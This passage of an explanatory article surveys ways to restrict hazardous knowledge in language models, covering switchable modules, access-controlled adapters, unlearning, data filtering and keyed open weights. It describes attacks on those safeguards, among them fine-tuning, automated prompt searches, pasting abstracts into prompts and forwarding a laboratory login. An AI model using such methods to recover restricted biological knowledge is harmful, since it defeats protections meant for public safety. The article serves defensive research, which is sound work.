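Two probabilities control what the shared weights learn. These weights include the core and everything else outside the modules.

- *Auxiliary spread* applies to restricted passages. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module are both on, and the module always learns. The auxiliary spread is the probability that the shared weights learn from the paper too.
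- *Core robustness* applies to general passages, from which the shared weights always learn. It is the probability that software also switches on a random module, which then learns from the passage as well.

Raising the auxiliary spread lets the shared weights benefit from what is generally useful in the restricted papers, but it also leaves more virology knowledge outside the virology module. Core robustness addresses the kind of damage that Cloud and colleagues had to repair. At 0, the model handles general text worse when a module is on, because the modules have never processed general text. If it is set to 1, the core comes to depend on a module being present and performs badly without one. Roland and colleagues set the auxiliary spread to 0.5 and core robustness to 0.2 for the 800-million-parameter model.

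### What the switch guarantees

If the server sets the virology switch to 0, the virology module's term in the sum is 0 × *E*(*h*), which is zero whatever the module's weights are and whatever internal state the prompt has produced. The layer's output therefore depends only on its input, the shared weights and any modules that are on. That output becomes the input to the next layer, where the same is true, and so on up to the probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token and runs the calculation again with the switch still at 0, so the virology module doesn't affect any part of the answer.

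Let θ stand for all the weights in use and φ for the weights of the virology module. With the virology switch at 0, the model's output *f* satisfies

*f*(*x*; θ, φ) = *f*(*x*; θ, φ′)

for every prompt *x* and any two sets of module weights φ and φ′. The provider could replace the virology module with random numbers, and every probability the anonymous user's session produced would stay the same. No jailbreak can invoke the module, because the equation also holds for prompts that nobody has written yet.

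The guarantee holds only if the server sets the switch correctly and keeps it at 0. It would also fail if the software reused internal states saved from the laboratory's session, because the module helped compute those states.

A more serious limit is that virology papers also help to shape the shared weights, θ, whenever the auxiliary spread is above 0, and switching the module off does not undo those changes. Virology can also reach the shared weights through general texts, as with Huang and Singh's public experts, and through papers that nobody labelled. Even general passages can have an indirect effect, because a module that happens to be on during training affects the gradients for the shared weights. The anonymous user's answers therefore still depend on the virology papers, even though they do not depend on the virology module.

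### Measuring what is left

To find out how much the shared weights know, Roland and colleagues compare the restricted model with an ordinary model trained on everything. They look up how far the ordinary model had got in its training when it was as good at virology as the restricted model is now:

compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model needed to reach the restricted model's loss) ÷ (steps it needed to reach its own final loss)

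A ratio of 1 means that the restricted model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model does. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for permitted subjects and 0 for forbidden ones.

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers after *s* steps is 7.54 × *s*^(−0.1), which gives a final loss of 3.0. If the restricted model's loss is 3.1, the ordinary model passed that point after about 7,200 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.72. The ordinary model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5.0%, and the restricted model about 4.5%. Because progress is slow late in training, a small difference in loss can produce a large difference in the ratio, so a ratio of 0.72 does not mean that the model has lost 28% of its virology knowledge.

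### Switching off a topic in children's stories

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on 2 million short children's stories sorted into 48 topics. Four topics each had a module, and the other 44 served as general text. The model had only 26 million parameters. In one configuration, only the module for alien encounters was on. The compute ratio for alien stories was 0.99, the same as for a model trained on data filtered to include them. For stories about deadlines, whose module was off, the ratio was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the filtered model.

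In one test story, a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home. With the alien module on, the model continued the story with a small alien in the yard. With the module off, the story still made sense, but it had tiny robots working in the fields instead of aliens.

The deadline stories were a better case than most. The table gives averages for GRAM and four alternatives:

- data filtering, with a separate model for each configuration
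- adapters trained on top of a model that had seen only the general stories
- MaxEnt, an unlearning method
- DEMix, a design that gives each domain its own full-sized block and has no shared core

In the last column, the researchers had fine-tuned each model on a small sample of the stories it was supposed to lack.

| Method | General stories | Topics switched on | Topics switched off | Switched off, then fine-tuned |
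|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Even a model trained without a topic scores 0.78 on it, because it learns grammar, common words and how a plot works from the other stories. GRAM's scores are very close to those of filtering in every column. Fine-tuning brought MaxEnt almost back to the level of the ordinary model, which suggests that MaxEnt had hidden the topics rather than removed them.

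Some restricted knowledge probably leaked into GRAM's shared weights in the main experiment, which used an auxiliary spread of 0.3 and gave an average of 0.77 for switched-off topics. When Roland and colleagues set the spread to 0, so that the restricted stories could not update the shared weights at all, the average was only 0.69. At a spread of 1, the average rose to 0.89, and fine-tuning took it to 0.97. GRAM may match filtering partly because its shared weights are also slightly worse at stories in general.

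A developer could stop most of this leakage by setting the spread to 0, but the model would perform worse. General performance fell from 0.97 at a spread of 1 to 0.90 at a spread of 0, and performance on permitted topics fell from 1.04 to 0.88.

The method also worked with more modules. With 20 restricted topics instead of four, general performance stayed at about 0.88 and performance on permitted topics at about 0.9. The ratio for switched-off topics rose slightly as modules were added, but never above about 0.74.

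### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

Children's stories about aliens have little in common with virology papers, whose subject overlaps with medicine and general biology. So Roland and colleagues trained the 800-million-parameter model on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens for each of four restricted domains. These were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

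GRAM's results were again close to those of data filtering on general text, permitted domains and forbidden domains. GRAM produced all five configurations in one training run, while filtering needed five runs. The four modules increased the number of weights the provider has to store by about a quarter. With the virology module on, the model reached a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology. In a few sample sentences, switching that module off mostly hurt the prediction of specialist terms such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly affected ordinary words.

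General performance stayed close to that of the ordinary model, so the harm Zhang and colleagues expected from dividing up the parameters seems avoidable at this scale. Entanglement still limits how much knowledge can be switched off, because anything the model needs for permitted biology has to stay on.

The researchers also ran their fine-tuning attack on these models, using 1.3% as much text from each restricted domain as the ordinary model had seen. Fine-tuning mostly reversed the unlearning. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, even though its shared weights had trained on the restricted papers. It sampled virology at three times the normal rate, with a spread of 0.5, so training updated the shared weights about 1.5 times on average for each virology passage. The virology module was on each time, which probably left the shared weights less to learn. Roland and colleagues now think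 that the normal sampling rate would be enough with a better way of combining updates.

Modules can also be used together. With all four on, the model predicted virology papers as well as it did with the virology module alone, although it had never trained in that configuration. Four switches give 2⁴ = 16 combinations of permissions from a single training run. A provider can also give partial access by setting a switch between 0 and 1, since performance on the domain rises smoothly with the setting, but the guarantee holds only at 0.

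### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. In this series they tested only the configuration that permits virology and forbids the other three domains. As the models grew, the compute ratio for forbidden domains fell, and fine-tuning recovered less. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size.

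The researchers suggest that a small model mostly learns generic language, which it can get from any text, while a larger one gains more from specialist papers, so withholding them weakens it more. But the ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that bigger models are still better at the forbidden subjects in absolute terms. A provider worried about a specific dangerous ability, such as explaining a particular laboratory method, can't rely on the falling ratio alone.

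The evidence is also weaker for the largest models, because the researchers trained the 2-billion- and 5-billion-parameter models only once each and the smaller ones three times each. They also changed how they combined updates for the largest model, which raised GRAM's score on permitted virology above the trend.

### Papers that nobody labelled

Data filtering depends on finding the restricted material. If the developer misses half of the virology papers, the model for anonymous users still trains on them. To simulate this, Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels at random and trained models with 400 million parameters. The filtered models trained on the unlabelled passages as general text. GRAM switched on every module for these passages and updated all the weights.

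With all modules off afterwards, GRAM's compute ratio for the restricted domains was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and separately trained adapters. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. GRAM therefore kept more virology out of the anonymous user's model than filtering did, even though unlabelled virology papers had directly updated its shared weights.

Cloud and colleagues saw the same effect in a small story model and call it absorption. Training on labelled papers first makes the virology module good at predicting virology text. When the model then trains on an unlabelled virology paper, the module is on and already predicts much of the paper well. The remaining errors are small, so the gradients are small and the shared weights change little.

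Absorption can also capture knowledge that the developer didn't label. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one position in the model's internal state, and tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento became associated with the same position. For virology, this would help catch related knowledge that the labels missed, but it might also pull permitted immunology knowledge into the restricted module.

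Removing labels at random is a fairly easy test. A real labelling system would tend to miss particular kinds of paper, perhaps those in other languages or from neighbouring fields, so the module might never be trained on labelled examples of them. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

### From predicting papers to answering questions

Almost all the results for GRAM measure how well a model predicts the next token. Prediction loss is a good guide to a model's general ability, but it does not show whether the anonymous user could get a particular restricted answer.

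These models also can't hold a conversation as assistants, because they haven't had instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses. In their July 2026 summary of the work, Roland and colleagues did not yet know how to instruction-tune a GRAM model. If the examples include virology questions and training updates all the weights, the shared weights could learn the restricted answers. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, had not applied it to production models by then.

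Roland and colleagues tried to recover the missing knowledge only by fine-tuning, and did not test jailbreaks or other prompt-based attacks. An ordinary jailbreak would have had little to bypass, since nobody had trained these models to refuse. Fine-tuning is in most respects the more powerful attack because it changes the weights, so the results are encouraging. The researchers argue that removing a capability gives stronger assurance against jailbreaks than training a model to behave or classifying its output. This is true of the module itself, because it contributes nothing to the output when switched off. For the shared weights, it depends on how little virology they have learned, which loss on research papers measures only indirectly.

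### A separate adapter for each domain

The adapters in Roland and colleagues' comparison are trained with a simpler, two-stage method. The developer trains a model on general text only, then freezes it and trains a separate adapter on each restricted domain. If the virology papers are labelled correctly, they are never used to update the shared weights, which closes the main gap in GRAM's guarantee. In the 800-million-parameter test, the adapter method did about as well as GRAM. But when the researchers switched on all four adapters at once, performance fell in every category. They also warn that adapters may not have the capacity for much larger collections of restricted text.

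Companies are more likely to start with a model that someone else trained. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) group an organisation's records into security domains by the credentials they require, then fine-tune one adapter on each domain. The service checks the user's login, looks up the permitted domains and activates the matching adapters. By their definition, the system works correctly if it generates every response using only the original model and the adapters for the user's domains. These adapters contain the restricted knowledge, so the service activates none of them for a user with no permissions. Locket's adapters instead teach a model to refuse.

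Jayaraman and colleagues propose two measures that would let an auditor check such a system from outside. Both compare how the model handles one domain's material with that domain's adapter and with another's.

The *utility gap index* is the average difference in answer quality between the right adapter and the wrong one. If the model answers 80% of a domain's questions correctly with the right adapter and 60% with the wrong one, the gap is 0.2. For exact-match accuracy, Jayaraman and colleagues consider a gap above 0.2 sufficient evidence that access control is working. A gap is evidence that the adapters make a difference, but in this example an unauthorised user still gets correct answers to 60% of the questions. The index also measures only the size of the difference, so an adapter that made answers in its own domain worse could score well.

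The *domain distinguishability index* uses a test from privacy research that estimates from a model's predictions whether a text was in its training data. The auditor applies the test to texts from the active domain and from another domain. One version of the index is the probability that the test ranks a random text from the active domain above a random text from the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The averages were between 0.93 and 1.00 on four datasets and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so an auditor could tell almost perfectly which adapter was on. This helps find bugs in the switching software, but it does not measure how much restricted information a user could obtain with the adapter off.

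How much protection adapters give depends on what the original model already knows. A company's private records were probably never on the web, so a model without the company's adapter would not know them. But one of the four collections covers hazardous knowledge such as virology, and switching off its adapter can't remove what Llama or Mistral learned about the subject in pretraining.

Serving users with several permissions may require training many adapters. Jayaraman and colleagues tested Llama with access to two domains at once, using a collection of factual questions divided into ten domains. The accuracy gap was 0.59 when they trained a new adapter on the combined data, but only 0.20 when they activated both existing adapters and 0.18 when they merged the two into one. Activating more than two adapters together led to what they call catastrophic performance degradation. Training a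 new adapter for every combination avoids this, but ten domains have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

AdapterSwap, a 2024 system by Fleshman and Van Durme that Sun and colleagues cite, is a predecessor of this approach. It was designed to control access and to remove data from models that developers keep training.

### Separate experts and a shared pool of neurons

A developer can isolate sources further by training an entire expert on each one. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) places FlexOlmo, a 2025 system by Shi and colleagues, in this group. FlexOlmo keeps each data source in its own expert within a mixture-of-experts model, so a developer can remove a source by removing its expert. Ghosal and colleagues object that experts trained apart can't learn from one another's data, and that the number of weights grows with the number of sources.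 DEMix's poor scores on the children's stories show that the lack of shared learning can do serious harm when each expert has little data and has to learn basic language for itself. FlexOlmo was not part of that test and may do much better with large sources.

A design called NULLs is meant to isolate millions of sources in one model. Each layer has a backbone of shared neurons and a pool of other neurons. Each source has a fixed random selection from the pool, which software can regenerate from the source's name. When the model trains on a document, the backbone and the selection for that document's source are on, and both learn.

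Unlike GRAM, which uses a low auxiliary spread to stop source-specific facts from reaching the backbone, this design relies on a tendency in training. When a fact appears in only one source, updates from every other source keep disturbing what the backbone learns about it. The neurons selected for that source suffer much less interference, so they learn the fact first. The errors are then small, so training does little to keep the fact in the backbone.

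Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000, of which each article used 100. Giving every article 100 neurons of its own would have required 600 million per layer. With random selections, two articles share on average

100 × 100 ÷ 8,000 = 1.25 neurons

and each neuron in the pool serves about 75,000 articles.

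To switch an article off, the researchers activated the selection for the most similar article instead of its own. The model then lost most facts that appeared only in that article and kept facts that appeared in several, much like a model retrained without the article. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. On four general tests, the model scored as well as a standard one, averaging 56.0% compared with 55.5%.

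This precision suits a publisher who wants one article removed, but it can be a drawback for access control, because a virology fact that appears in ten papers remains in the model after any one of them is removed. The provider would have to treat all the virology papers as a single source before training began. The overlap between sources' neurons also weakens the guarantee. When another source's neurons are active, about one in 80 of the forbidden source's neurons is still on, so the output is not strictly independent of the weights that source trained. Permanently deleting the forbidden source's neurons would restore the independence, but it would also remove about one neuron in 80 from every other source. Somebody also has to choose which source's neurons to activate for each question. The researchers made that choice in the experiments. If a service made it from the wording of the prompt,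 it would need a separate list, tied to the user's account, of sources that it must never activate.

A second experiment comes closer to restricting a whole subject. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on web text sorted into 5,000 topics, and treated the seven Harry Potter books as an additional topic. With the neurons for the books switched off, the model's loss on their text matched that of a model that had never seen them. When fine-tuned on part of the books, the two models also learned the text at about the same pace, whereas the same fine-tuning reversed the effect of a standard unlearning method within 10 steps.

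Ghosal and colleagues also attacked the model through its prompt, which Roland and colleagues did not do with GRAM. They used an automated search to find the shortest prompt that made the model reproduce a given passage from the books, then compared the prompt's length with the passage's. With the books' neurons off, the passages were about as hard to extract as from the model that had never seen the books. But the search looked only for exact passages, and a virology fact would be just as useful to an attacker if reworded.

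## What can a prompt still obtain when the restricted part is off?

If the provider's server has correctly switched off the virology module, the anonymous user's prompt can't reach that module but can still draw on the remaining weights and anything the user types in. A restricted fact may be absent from those weights, or it may be present but not appear in the model's outputs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) draws this distinction between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the outputs.

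Unlearning is meant to remove the restricted knowledge from a model. If it worked, a provider could give the anonymous user an unlearned copy and keep the original for the laboratory.

### Testing whether unlearning removes facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a way to tell whether unlearning has removed a fact or only hidden it. They use facts that nobody could guess from other facts, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed this fact, the new weights give no clue to which year the model originally learned:

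*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

Here θ stands for the weights before unlearning, *U*(θ) for the weights afterwards and *Y* for the answer. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn five groups of facts, then fine-tuned it on four of them (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth (157 facts). Because the facts are independent, this fine-tuning can't teach the model the fifth group, so any improvement on that group must come from undoing whatever was keeping the model from answering.

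They tried three unlearning methods on dates of historical events, general exam questions and questions about hazardous subjects. To score each method, they used

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning) ÷ (accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning)

The rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in pretraining. If the original model scored 70%, for example, the unlearned one would score at least about 62%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. Most of the information was therefore still in the weights. In one test with historical dates, stronger unlearning badly damaged the model's other knowledge, and fine-tuning still recovered the dates.

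The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, and a model that had never seen the birthdays could reach 31.2% accuracy. Tests on recently taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

### Recovery by prompt and by fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger's attack changes the weights, which the anonymous user can't do. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) also tested what a prompt can recover. It used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for knowledge of hazardous biology. Without protection, the model scored 64.4%.

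The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly after two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, and after ordinary refusal training on the same subject. RMU disturbs the model's internal state when it processes hazardous text, while NPO trains the model to make known answers less likely.

| Protection | No attack | Prompt text found by automated search | Fine-tuning on 10 examples from outside the hazardous material |
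|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 46.0 | 52.7 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 49.0 | 57.0 |

With RMU, the prompt recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy and fine-tuning about 92%. Ten examples on other subjects can't teach a model hazardous biology, so the model must already have had the knowledge. Unlearning was not clearly better than refusal training. NPO was the most resistant, but it also reduced the model's general ability.

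The prompt results show what a suitable prompt can obtain. An anonymous user may obtain less, because the search for the prompt text needed the model's weights. But the researchers fitted the text to only six questions and it worked across the test, so other attackers could reuse it.

Multiple-choice scores can also overstate how much useful knowledge an attacker gets. The attacked RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. If the prompt only restored the model's ability to spot likely-looking options, that might explain NPO's 46.0%, but probably not all of RMU's 53.9%.

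### What newer unlearning methods changed

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a capability has been removed. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on text in both languages. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

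This suggests a remedy, which is to unlearn first and then train a new model to imitate the result. The new model copies the permitted behaviour without inheriting the old weights. A variant that needs less compute partly scrambles the old weights instead of starting again. At its strongest setting, this variant resisted relearning as well as perfect data filtering did, using 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining. Those results come from small models and simple tasks, and the method would still take a lot of compute for a commercial model.

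*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) keeps the old weights but changes where unlearning edits them. It found that when a model reads hazardous biology, the strongest patterns in its internal state mostly correspond to common English words and broad terms such as "virus", which harmless text also uses. Existing unlearning methods concentrate their edits on these patterns, so they damage general ability, and fine-tuning on similar text easily reverses the edits.

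RepSelect weakens the part of each edit that falls on the strongest patterns. For each of the 512 strongest, it keeps the fraction

λ(min) ÷ λ

where λ is the strength of the pattern and λ(min) is the strength of the weakest of the 512. If a pattern has a strength of 20 and the weakest has 2, RepSelect keeps 10% of the edit along that pattern. More of the change then falls on specialised patterns, such as those for a particular virus strain.

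Sondej and colleagues tested whether a prompt could recover unlearned knowledge by placing five worked examples before each question. On hazardous biology, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.7% without unlearning, 51.1% with NPO, 29.4% with RMU and 0.1% with RepSelect. They had tuned every method against this attack, so the methods may work less well against one a provider hadn't anticipated.

In a separate test, fine-tuning raised the average probability that the RepSelect model gave each token of a correct answer from 0.017 to only 0.033. An adaptive attack raised it to 0.023. Since that attack did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, its result adds little evidence that the model is robust.

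Sondej and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, because jailbreaks target refusal training, which their models lacked. But RMU doesn't depend on refusals either, and Łucki and colleagues still used an automated search to find prompt text that recovered much of what RMU had suppressed. RepSelect resisted five worked examples in the prompt, but that doesn't show how well it would resist such a search.

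Other recent work focuses on fine-tuning too. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that Zephyr-7B with NPO answered 63% of hazardous biology questions correctly after fine-tuning on 60 samples, close to the unprotected score that Łucki and colleagues measured. With the paper's added protection, it answered 36% correctly. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports improvements on biology, cybersecurity and historical dates.

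Such results depend on how thoroughly the attacker searches for good training settings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), which appeared before RepSelect, tested several well-known methods. Some slowed relearning when training steps were small, but none prevented it once the researchers tried a wide enough range of step sizes.

### Knowledge that the model never learned

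Data filtering avoids the problem of hidden knowledge if the filter catches the restricted material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the most heavily filtered model, the filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier to put harmless documents back in the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

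O'Brien and colleagues also scored each possible answer without showing the model the others, to stop it from picking likely-looking options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version of the test.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, in about 10,000 steps. That is roughly 600 times as much text as Roland and colleagues used against GRAM. The filtered models resisted far more fine-tuning than earlier defences, which attackers could usually undo within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge, because they had never learned it. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal state on blocked material but leaves the knowledge in place.

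On average, the filtered models did better than models with circuit breaking against an automated search for prompt text, but worse against prompts containing 16 worked examples. Combining the two defences improved resistance to the worked examples.

These models were also fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, and they did no instruction tuning. They deliberately set their filter to remove too much rather than too little. A filter that missed many papers would give weaker protection, as Roland and colleagues found when they removed half of the labels.

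### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but adding circuit breaking made them much less likely to give the right answer even when the prompt contained it. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

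A provider could also use this ability to control access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use knowledge in databases that the provider's models may read only when serving trusted users. The server would act as an external gate, fetching relevant papers and adding them to the prompt for the virology laboratory but fetching nothing for the anonymous user.

The laboratory might get less from a model given the papers than from one trained on them, especially for questions that draw on hundreds of papers at once. The provider would also have to run the laboratory's sessions without circuit breaking, or the model might fail to use the papers.

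### Working out a restricted answer

Some restricted answers follow from facts that the model is allowed to know. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who wants a model to know nothing about tigers. The model knows what a cat is, and it needs "big" and "striped" to describe a zebra. A user can therefore describe a big, striped cat in the prompt and ask questions about it, even if the model has never read about tigers. Removing "cat", "big" and "striped" would prevent this but also damage what the model knows about other animals.

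A model could partly answer the anonymous user's question about viral surface proteins from general knowledge. Antibodies bind to the parts of a protein they can reach, and biochemistry helps predict which parts those are. A model that knows general immunology and biochemistry could therefore suggest likely regions without having read a virology paper, but it could not deduce the result of a particular experiment in the same way. Restrictions should protect specific findings better than conclusions that follow from a textbook.

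The problem may grow as models improve, because a more able model can complete longer chains of reasoning. Suppose an answer takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes all ten with probability

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

At 95% per step, the figure is about 60%. The model that reasons better fills the same gap in its training far more often.

Shumailov and colleagues make their argument without experiments. Deeb and Roger deliberately tested facts that a model can't infer, so their results can't show how much inference helps. O'Brien and colleagues' results are more informative. Their filtered models kept their general abilities but still scored at chance on hazardous biology when they couldn't compare the answer options, so inference seems to have helped them very little. However, those models were small and answered without reasoning first.

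*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. GRAM showed a similar trend. One would expect the opposite if larger models were inferring the missing knowledge. But Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters and GRAM's had 5 billion, so the trend might not continue in models that can reason at length.

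A more direct test would use questions whose answers experts can derive from permitted papers alone. Researchers could give these questions to filtered models of increasing ability, with and without time to reason, and see whether the scores rise.

### Ways round a correct gate

Even if the model has no virology knowledge, can't infer the answer, and is behind a gate that works perfectly, the anonymous user can still look for a published paper on surface proteins and read it or paste it into the conversation. They can also ask another company's model or download an open one. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months, so restricting one leading model may not keep an ability scarce for long.

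The user might also know somebody at the laboratory who could log in, ask the question and forward the answer. The gate would have worked as intended, because the credential was genuine.

A provider can make this harder by limiting how much each account can ask and investigating unusual use. These measures would work better against large leaks than against one forwarded answer. Large leaks could do additional harm, because an attacker might use thousands of expert answers to fine-tune an open model.

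How much web search weakens a restriction depends on how much the model adds to what a person could do with search alone. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person can use a search tool without a model, so the model may provide little extra help. Their test doesn't measure that help, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. A model would probably help more with papers that a non-expert can't follow.

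### Measuring the attacker's extra work

A partial restriction can still be useful if it forces attackers to take more time or find more skilled help. The fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, so computing was not much of an obstacle. Good training text may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting suitable text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. They acknowledge that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such text affects the attack's success.

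To test resistance to an attacker who has the weights, researchers could measure how much restricted text the model must be trained on to reach a chosen score. They should compare this with the amount needed by a model that has never seen the subject. If an unlearned model needs 1 million tokens and a filtered one needs 100 million, unlearning creates only 1% of the obstacle that filtering does. Deeb and Roger note that relearning times are hard to interpret without a reliable comparison like this.

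For an attacker who can only send prompts, the best measure would be what people manage to do. Researchers could give novices a harmless task that needs similar skills and assign them at random to one of three groups, with no model, the restricted model or the unrestricted model. Suppose that 20% finish without the model, 26% with the restricted version and 50% with the unrestricted one. The restriction then removes

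(50 − 26) ÷ (50 − 20) = 80%

of the help that the model would have given. The researchers should also record how long people take, since a restriction might delay them without stopping them. All three groups should have web search and any other models that the public can use. Otherwise, the experiment would credit the restriction with blocking help that a real attacker could get elsewhere.

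## Can a secret key rearrange the model's computation?

A developer who publishes a model's weights can hold back a restricted module, but then the virology laboratory needs a separate file of trained weights, and outside researchers can't study the whole model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (June 2026) proposes a Tiered Language Model, in which the developer publishes all the weights and keeps only a short key secret. Without the key, the weights run as an ordinary public model. The key lists pairs of components to swap, and swapping them turns the same weights into a second model, which can have extra knowledge.

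### One set of weights in two arrangements

The key moves about 5% of the parameters by swapping neurons and attention heads between layers. Attention heads let the model draw on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Each swap exchanges two neurons or two heads, along with the weights that connect them to the rest of their layers. In a timing test on a 180-million-parameter model, the key swapped 2 pairs of heads and 878 pairs of neurons.

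A toy network with four neurons shows the effect. Its internal state is a single number, and each neuron reads the number that enters its layer and adds something to it:

- A adds the number itself.
- B adds 1.
- C adds 3.
- D adds twice the number.

The public model has A and B in its first layer and C and D in its second. The key swaps A and C to produce a second model. Both models start from 1.

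| Model | First layer | Result | Second layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | A and B | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | C and D | 3 + 3 + 6 = 12 |
| Keyed | C and B | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | A and D | 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 |

The neurons are the same, but A now receives 5 instead of 1, and D receives 5 instead of 3. Swapping A with B would change nothing because they are in the same layer, which adds up their outputs, so useful swaps have to cross layers.

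Making the same swaps again restores the public model exactly. The key for McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, a small research model, is a separate file that software applies to the loaded weights. McGill-NLP published that key with the weights, so the release demonstrates the method but doesn't restrict access.

The key is small because it lists positions and contains no trained weights. For a model with 650 million parameters, the researchers estimate that the key would be about 13 kilobytes at best, compared with 11 megabytes for an adapter that could do a similar job. Applying the key took less than 2 milliseconds.

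### Training both arrangements

A developer can't add a key to a finished model. Random swaps to 5% of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary open model, lowered its score on a broad knowledge test from 74.7% to 50.8%. The developer therefore has to train the model for both arrangements from the start.

In the first stage, both arrangements learn from the same public text. The weights that the key moves learn only from the keyed model's errors, while all the others learn from both:

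- for a weight that the key moves, gradient = *g*(keyed)
- for any other weight, gradient = 0.5 *g*(public) + 0.5 *g*(keyed)

Suppose *g*(public) is 2 and *g*(keyed) is 4. Training uses the keyed gradient, 4, for a weight that moves and the average, 3, for one that doesn't. Because the public model's gradient isn't used to train the 5% of weights that move, the public model comes to rely more on the other 95%, and later changes to the moving weights damage it less.

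Training both models at every step roughly doubles the compute required. Training the keyed model at only one step in 20 worked nearly as well and added about 5%. In a separate comparison, the public model needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

The second stage adds the restricted knowledge. The developer freezes the 95% and trains only the moving weights, in their keyed arrangement, on the private data. But the public model uses those weights too. Suppose training changes neuron A in the toy network so that it adds twice its input. The keyed result rises from 20 to 25, as intended, but the public result also rises, from 12 to 15.

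To limit this side effect, the loss has a second term:

*L* = *L*(private) + 0.1 × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the public model's predictions have moved from those it made before this stage. If it used to give two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and now gives them 0.6 and 0.4, then

KL = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.09

The researchers calculate KL only on public text. This stage doesn't directly train the public model to do badly on private material, so they had to test whether it did.

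### What the key unlocked

The researchers trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters on English web text. They then gave the keyed models three kinds of private training.

The larger model was trained on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed model got steadily better at predicting Spanish, while the public model did not improve. Both remained about as good at English as before.

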